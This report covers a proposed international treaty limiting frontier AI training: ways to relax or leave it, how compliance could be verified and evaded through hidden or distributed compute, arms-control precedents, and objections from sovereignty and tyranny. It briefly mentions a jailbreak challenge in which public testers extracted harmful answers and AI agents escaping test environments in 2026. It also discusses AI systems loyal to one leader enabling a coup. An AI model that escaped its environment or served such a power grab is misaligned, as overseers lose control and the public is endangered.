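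Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements on arms control and the environment, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a single country can leave. An AI treaty would need such criteria, because most of its supporters want development to resume in a safer form.

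A relaxation condition, in Finke's terms, is a condition that must hold before members raise the limit on training compute. Finke proposes four tests for one:

- **Accuracy:** it should hold only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether it holds.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government should have a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
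- **Precedent:** earlier treaties should have used something similar with success.

Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates the options as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
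| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but it is difficult to measure. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system. None got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

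Finke therefore recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Researchers would have time to learn what safety requires while the limits are in force. However, a member that wants the limits to end has a reason to reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of only some members could be enough, which would help if the United States and China were both among them and wanted to continue.

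A member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need time to leave and resume their own work before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

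This calculation works for a limit near the frontier, where one training run needs a huge data centre, but not for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 12 days, and a country could put them in an existing building. To enforce a limit that low, members would have to keep the chips out of the country entirely.

The two proposals also require notice before withdrawal for opposite reasons. Finke wants a short notice period so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up, and would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues want a full year so that the other members can remove the departing country's chips. A government that believes it could control superintelligence will want the right to leave at short notice, in case it has to race an outsider, but winning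 that race would not help if superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it.

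## Could anyone check that states comply?

A limit on frontier AI will not restrain a country that can break it unnoticed. Verifying compliance mostly means checking chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that a state's declared data centres do only what the state says they do and that it has no undeclared ones.

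Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale computing (thousands of chips running for months) through six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

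### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Few factories make advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip and track it through packaging and shipping to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for now, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

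A chip could also help to verify its location. A server at a known location sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

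Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures and think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with the equivalent of 100 fits in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also have limits, since smelters,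 paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night, as data centres do.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them, but could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state was hiding them.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. In training, an H100 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. With 10,000 of them:

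- time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days
- time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP = 250 million seconds, or about eight years

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its ban at the lower figure, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their limit at the higher one. A hidden site could break the lower limit in days, but the resulting model would be nothing new, because dozens of models are already past that level. Training a much more capable model would take far longer, giving other countries time to find the site. A higher limit is harder to break, but a model trained past it is more likely to be dangerous.

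### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres today. They can count the chips, compare the wiring with the plans, fit seals and cameras, and come back without notice. But they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that giving inspectors greater access can often make up for missing verification technology. In the extreme case, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off, which is reliable but prevents the owner from using them at all.

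Less drastic methods try to identify what a computer is being used for. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are.

A more promising method lets inspectors check the work afterwards without seeing it:

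1. A device on the network cables calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data that enters or leaves the data centre. Changing the data would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that both sides have checked.
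4. Computers there confirm the match, repeat the declared work and report only whether it followed the rules.

If the operator has falsified a share p of its records and the inspectors check k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

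*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the first step. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because an optical splitter lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors. The device also scrambles the timing of messages and rewrites their headers, because an operator could hide information in either. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not prevent a secret training run, but it should make sending the resulting model out through the cables very hard. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

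Checking an AI computation by repeating it is also difficult, because the results can differ slightly each time. An operator might hide information in those differences.

Features inside the chips could reveal more. Nvidia's H100 can already prove which software it is running, but Ansari found that this did not yet work across the many chips that frontier training uses at once. A secure counter of a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Some designs would also shut a chip down unless an authority kept renewing its licence.

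Another problem with such features, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China therefore could not rule out that an American chip's reporting feature also spied on its owner. They think separate devices could be ready much sooner, perhaps within several months of focused work. Even so, they judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that it should be possible after five years of serious effort.

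That effort has barely begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots under way in 2026. Amodo, a British engineering firm, is building a system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats their computations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Tom Milton, Amodo's head, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on verification full time and that total spending has been below £15 million. Milton is asking the British government to support such work, so he has a reason to stress how small the field is.

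### Employees and spies

A secret frontier project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Suppose each has a 2% chance of exposing the project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one exposes it is 18% with 10 people and 87% with 100. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work. Interviews have the same weakness, although inspectors who question people separately may notice that their stories differ.

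Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and tracking chip purchases. But a government that finds a violation this way may be unable to convince others without exposing its source.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Whether each new chip reaches a declared site | Chips sold earlier or smuggled | Possible soon |
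| Satellite and power data | Where large data centres are | Small sites, and what any site computes | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Which chips a declared site has | The work they do, and undeclared sites | Available now |
| Network taps and repeated work | Whether the operator's records are true | Undeclared sites, and data that someone carries out | Pilots in 2026 |
| New features inside chips | Operations performed, and software used | Older chips, and hidden flaws in new ones | About five to eight years |
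| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and sites | Projects with loyal or frightened staff | Available now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and sites | Whatever a rival hides well | Available now, with uncertain results |

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

As algorithms improve, inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller projects. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes:

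10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

That is 1,000 chips for 29 days. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the same capability will need one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years, or about 37 chips for 29 days. Those chips would fit in five ordinary AI servers.

Until recently, the standard estimate was that the computation needed for a given level of language model performance fell threefold a year. It comes from a study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which found that the computation needed halved about every eight months. Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic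 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025 and forecasts about 20 times for the following year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed for 29 days after three years | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 125 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 37 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 | 2 years |
| 20 times | 1, for under four days | 1.5 years |

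The last column matters because Scher and colleagues' draft requires no report for runs below 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar also buys 49% more AI chip performance each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of the run by a factor of almost 90 in three years.

The higher estimates probably overstate what a secret project could achieve. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including the outputs of stronger models, and an agreement would stop developers from building new models of that kind. Gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that ten years of progress may have made very small runs, of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, only 20 times more efficient, compared with thousands of times for large ones. A group with one chip therefore cannot count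 on a large laboratory's efficiency gains. Past rates also come from a period when anyone could do the research.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed limit would not stay effective for decades. Members could lower the limit or restrict research. Lowering it would require them to find ever smaller sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks any halt that lasts more than a few months will probably need some restrictions on research.

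### Ways round the checks

A developer could split a training run among many small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a project whose sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, nobody has to declare a cluster of 16 H100s. A developer with 63 such clusters could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

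Barnett suggests several responses, including a limit on the memory in undeclared clusters, a lower limit on their size, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. A skilled developer could disguise the traffic but would still need 1,000 chips, which would be hard to buy unnoticed if new chips were registered. Splitting a run is therefore most useful to someone who already has chips when the agreement begins.

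Running a model is much harder to police than training one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors could require large data centres to run only approved models, but they would also have to find very small clusters. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards may be too difficult.

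Limits on research would be difficult to police too. A classified programme would be as closed to inspectors as a military data centre, and interviews with researchers would be much less useful once AI systems do most of the research. Controlling large training runs still helps, because a new method usually requires a large run to produce a frontier model. However, better algorithms weaken this control.

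Hashes reduce the risk that inspectors will steal secrets, but the secure facility that repeats the work would hold secrets from both sides. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought to be safe from a skilled state's hackers, and a shared facility would be an obvious target.

Milton suggests trial inspections in data centres, similar to the mock weapons inspections Britain held at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, which would make later inspections less threatening. They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years of work.

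### The record of arms control

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but had no right to inspect it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected in 1989 and revealed its size, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

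Governments later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Critics could make the same objections to AI inspections.

Missile treaties had a better record. The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors checked the destruction, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001.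 In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after failing to get Russia to comply.

The nuclear inspectorate had missed Iraq's secret programme, but in 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused the inspectors further access and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked.

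Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological programme. Governments put inspections into missile treaties partly because missiles are large and easy to count, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Large data centres are more like missiles in this respect, but a treaty that depended on controlling small clusters and research on algorithms would have the less encouraging precedent of biological weapons.

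### How much certainty is enough?

Verification does not have to catch every violation. During the debate on the 1987 missile treaty, Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, said the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it.

Even a modest chance of detection can deter a government if the punishment is large enough, as in the race game. Using several detection methods raises that chance. If three methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and are independent, together they have an 88% chance. They might not be independent, though, because one good hiding place might defeat all three.

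False alarms are a less obvious problem. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 data centres, one of which is cheating, and raises an alarm for 90% of cheats and 1% of honest sites. It would produce about 11 alarms, at most one of them real. A government that punished every operator who set off an alarm would mostly punish honest ones, so members need a way to follow up alarms before they accuse anyone, such as inspections at short notice. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would produce false alarms.

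Members also need time to respond to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that starts to cheat later can catch up with the frozen frontier faster. In the paper's main example, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, but less than six if it starts two years later. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring over time, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to its members. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but the example suggests that cheaper verification and limits on new chips could determine how long a pause lasts.

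How reliably an agreement must detect violations also depends on what a single violation could do. If the main fear is that a rival will get ahead, members can tolerate small violations, because satellites, inspectors and intelligence agencies already have a good chance of finding a project large enough to change who leads. But if one secret run could produce an AI that nobody can control, a 95% chance of detection would still miss one attempt in twenty, and no method available in 2026 is even that reliable for a small, well-hidden site. A limit as low as Scher and colleagues' leaves some margin for undetected violations.

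## Does international control violate sovereignty or concentrate power?

A government might trust the inspectors and still refuse to join an agreement because it objects to who would be in charge. Four such objections often appear together, though they need different answers:

1. Foreigners should not decide a country's technology policy.
2. The officials of an international body answer to no voters.
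3. Control over AI could become control over everything, so a global authority might turn into a tyranny.
4. Powerful countries would write the rules and lock everyone else out.

American officials mostly object to foreign control and to unelected bureaucrats. Libertarian economists and technology investors are more likely to fear tyranny. Complaints about exclusion come mainly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, often from governments that want the UN to do more about AI.

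### The American position

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, set out the American position at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, he said that a good future with AI would come from free citizens, prudent statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not from "bureaucratic management". He argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation, holds back innovation and makes people more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also called existential risk an ideological fixation.

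Kratsios warned that misuse of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen systems of political control, but he trusted American law and cooperation between governments to deal with this. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that his speech was a change of tone for the United States and that other countries disagreed about whether the Security Council should have a role in governing AI.

A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". It also called compliance with arms control and non-proliferation treaties essential. The government therefore accepts that binding international limits on dangerous technology can be legitimate, but denies that AI needs them. Kratsios repeated the rejection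 at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Trump made the argument at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes him as rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also proposed renaming AI "super intelligence" and said its critics were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he put the United States ahead of China "by a lot" and promised that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l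 regulation on AI* (2026) says the Department of Justice would watch the industry. Trump also urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court and attacked "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", though he was talking about the UN in general.

The comparison with climate change is weak. The 12-year figure probably comes from a 2018 IPCC report, which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. It did not predict that everyone would be dead by then. The people warning about AI in September also included the heads of the companies that build it. A sceptic could make a better comparison by pointing out that countries can join a climate agreement, bear the costs and watch large emitters carry on as before. But that is a reason to insist on verification and on the membership of the main rivals.

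Oversight by the Justice Department does little for other countries. Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law. They could charge a company whose employees used a model to hack a hospital, but the law against hacking does not specify how the company must test its next model. Foreign governments also have no say over whom American prosecutors investigate.

*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the American position to trade. A July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims to get other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. Kratsios offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American equipment. Such a partner could make its own AI laws but would still depend on American suppliers and export licences.

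### Is joining a treaty a loss of sovereignty?

In 1921 German officials refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying weapons for Poland, through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of every country at peace with Germany, but Germany argued that the treaty could not take away its right to stay neutral in a war between Poland and Russia. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923. It accepted that treaties restrict what a state may do, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

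The usual reply to the sovereignty objection is that if the United States ratified an AI treaty, Americans would still have decided their own technology policy, part of which would be a promise to other countries. In return, the US would get some control over what China does, which it cannot get by legislating alone. Most treaties also let a member leave after a period of notice. Finke notes that when a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the general law of treaties lets a member leave only if the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies such a right, or all parties agree. A government worried about sovereignty should therefore insist on an explicit exit clause.

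The *Wimbledon* case also shows that a state's consent can mean little. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, under the threat of invasion. Under the modern law of treaties, an agreement is void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, but not if it used ordinary economic pressure. A small country that joined an AI treaty because it would otherwise lose its supply of chips would have consented in law, although it might have had no real choice.

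The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow attacks on non-members' data centres. Consent cannot justify these attacks either, because a treaty imposes no duties on a state that has not accepted it.

Another problem is inspectors' access to data centres. Lawfare cites an index by the think tank CNAS that lists nearly 130 national initiatives, in more than 50 countries, to build AI free from foreign control. It argues that the most important legal protection for AI sovereignty is against other states' unauthorised access to training infrastructure. Inspections with a government's consent would be authorised, but a government that has spent billions on AI independence may be reluctant to consent.

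Governments have overcome this reluctance before. According to Finke, nuclear inspections gave an international body a level of control unprecedented for a voluntary agreement, and states accepted them because they believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster. If Finke is right, much of the dispute about sovereignty is a dispute about how dangerous AI is. Leaders who think AI could kill their citizens will probably consider inspections worth some loss of control, while those who think the danger is a hoax will see them as an intrusion with no benefit.

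### The duty not to harm other states

Sovereignty can also be an argument for international rules:

1. Every state has authority over its own territory, and states are equal in this respect.
2. A state's authority therefore does not include a right to expose people in other states to serious harm.
3. A state that hosts dangerous AI development exposes them to such harm without their consent.

Under this argument, the other states may demand precautions but may not take over the host's AI policy, because they have a claim only against the risk that reaches them. The argument also depends on the third premise, so someone who thinks frontier AI is about as dangerous as ordinary software can accept the first two premises and reject the conclusion.

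International law already contains a version of this argument. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Although nobody proved who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. The Trail Smelter tribunal had already applied a similar idea to pollution, in a case the United States brought and won.

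Lawyers call the standard of care due diligence. A state must take reasonable measures, and if it does, it is not at fault merely because an accident still happens. Each government cannot decide for itself what is reasonable. A commentary from Columbia Law School discusses two international courts' recent opinions on duties to protect the environment. The law of the sea tribunal said that due diligence does not depend "largely on the discretion of a State", and the International Court of Justice agreed that judges should apply an objective test. Relevant factors include scientific information, the risk of harm and international standards. Even a voluntary standard for AI testing could therefore have some legal effect, because a court could use it to decide what a careful government would have required.

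Draft rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 fit frontier AI quite well in one respect, because they cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm abroad as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. A government would have to authorise such an activity in advance, assess the risk, and notify and consult the countries at risk. But the rules are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm through physical consequences. They might cover an AI agent that shut down a foreign power station, but probably not one that copied a database.

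It is less clear whether a general duty of care applies to software. In a 2021 article on cyber operations, Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argued that several existing duties, including those from Corfu Channel and the law on cross-border harm, together require states to act against harmful activity online. *A general obligation of due diligence* (2024) questions whether anyone can derive duties for every kind of activity from such broad principles. The US government told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation of due diligence.

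AI adds a further difficulty because an agent may cause damage that no person intended. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) suggests judging states' cyber operations by their effects, by what caused them and by what was reasonably foreseeable. Applied to the break-ins of 2026, a foreseeability test would probably treat the first escape from a test environment more leniently than the next one, because after the companies' disclosures a host government could hardly argue that it did not know such accidents were possible.

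Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton want lawyers to respond to AI companies' warnings with urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026). Koh also belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts whose statements on how international law applies to cyber operations have each attracted more than 100 signatures. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group plans to address AI as well. Such statements can influence governments and judges, but they do not bind anyone.

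Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another country could not normally sue them there over AI without their agreement. Albania accepted the court's jurisdiction in the Corfu Channel case but still took more than 40 years to settle the compensation it owed.

A treaty could make it easier to claim compensation by removing the need to prove carelessness. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the launch was. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would give host governments a financial reason to supervise their developers while letting each government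 decide how to do it. The rule would not help after a catastrophe so severe that no one was left to pay or claim compensation.

### Who answers to the voters?

American voters would still have some power over an AI treaty. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and a later Congress could override it in domestic law, though this would break a promise to other countries. Most officials who regulate medicines or aircraft are also unelected, and voters control them only through the politicians who appoint them and define their powers.

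The political scientist Robert Dahl made a more careful version of the objection in a 1999 essay, *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* He thought that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in well-run democracies, and that the problem gets worse as decisions move to more distant bodies. He wanted governments to weigh this loss of democratic control against the benefits of such bodies, and did not conclude that countries should avoid them.

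Countries give up the most sovereignty when an international body can change the rules after they have joined. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, even members that vote against a tighter limit have to follow it. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the protocol's members about a pesticide, methyl bromide, as law that American courts could enforce, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand over such a power. The problem would be worse for an AI treaty, because its limits would need frequent changes to keep up with advances in algorithms, and going back to every parliament each time would take too long. A sensible compromise would let officials make small technical changes within a range that legislatures had approved in advance.

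Voters might have only indirect influence over an international body, but they are not in charge when AI is left to the companies either. Voters outside the countries where those companies are based might gain influence from such a body.

### Could a global authority become a tyranny?

The investor Peter Thiel is a prominent supporter of this objection. In a June 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, he warned that someone could take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk until frightened people accepted a world government to protect them. He considers this a greater danger than the risks themselves.

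The economist Bryan Caplan gave a fuller argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). In Caplan's account, totalitarian governments have ended or softened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system, and partly because people could see that other countries were richer and freer. Under a world government there would be no other countries to compare with, and technology might help rulers choose loyal successors. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also suggested that a permanent one might be worse than extinction.

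AI strengthens this worry because it could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that soldiers and officials can refuse to obey, while AI systems loyal to one leader would not. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems might therefore seize power without wide support. That group could be the staff of an international laboratory, but could equally be a company's executives or the head of a government.

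Bostrom examined how much control a dangerous technology might require in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, which has three features:

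- Governments cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems.
- People have such varied motives that at least a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He imagines, for example, a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Civilization might survive there only if governments watched everyone all the time. Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears an ironically named "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials respond when software detects something suspicious. He does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis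 is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could help a despot or lock in a bad regime.

Critics like Thiel see Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", a surveillance device that everyone would wear, as an example of where fear of technology leads. But Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of control, and frontier AI does not yet need the more intrusive one. If only a few states and companies can do something dangerous, governments have to hold each other to binding rules and supervise those companies. Universal surveillance becomes necessary only if almost anyone can do it. In 2026 a frontier training run takes thousands of chips, so inspectors can monitor data centres without monitoring most people.

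This could change during a long agreement, because better algorithms would let fewer and fewer chips do the same training. Inspectors would then have to move from large data centres to offices, and later to homes. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research to prevent this, but that means monitoring scientists instead. The tyranny objection is therefore fairly weak against a few years of inspections at large sites and much stronger against a halt lasting decades.

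The risk of concentrating power also depends on whether the authority would have powerful AI of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no nuclear weapons or army, and its inspectors left North Korea when the government ordered them out. An AI inspectorate would likewise have no frontier models, so it could delay or embarrass a government but could hardly rule one. MAGIC, the proposed single laboratory, would have the most capable AI in the world and no competitors. Anyone who took control of it would have the kind of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

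Many people seem to prefer delaying advanced AI to letting one group monopolise it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a particular group. He reported in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) that a majority chose delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a representative sample, but people can evidently fear concentrated power and still support limits on AI.

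Critics who warn about tyranny often compare a global authority with today's world, in which many countries and companies have good AI. The relevant comparison is with how the race might end. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever masters AI first wins. If he is right, one country or company will win and everyone else will lose, which is a concentration of power too. Let r be the chance that an unrestrained race ends in one group's lasting domination, a the chance that an authority itself becomes a tyranny, and f the chance that a race winner still takes over despite the authority's efforts, as a share of r. Counting only the risk of domination, and adding the two dangers together, the authority is the safer choice when:

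a + f × r < r

Suppose the chance of a takeover without an international authority (r) is 10%, and the authority would prevent 60% of such takeovers. The fraction that would still happen (f) is then 0.4, and having the authority is safer as long as its own chance of becoming tyrannical (a) is below 6%. Nobody can measure these numbers, but someone who thinks AI will spread widely and never give anyone a decisive lead should put r near zero, which makes almost any chance of a tyrannical authority too high. Someone who expects a decisive lead should expect power to become concentrated even without an authority.

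### Rules that lock others out

At the Security Council in September 2025, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Internet coverage was 38% in Africa and over 68% worldwide. Attaf said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for AI, especially in military uses.

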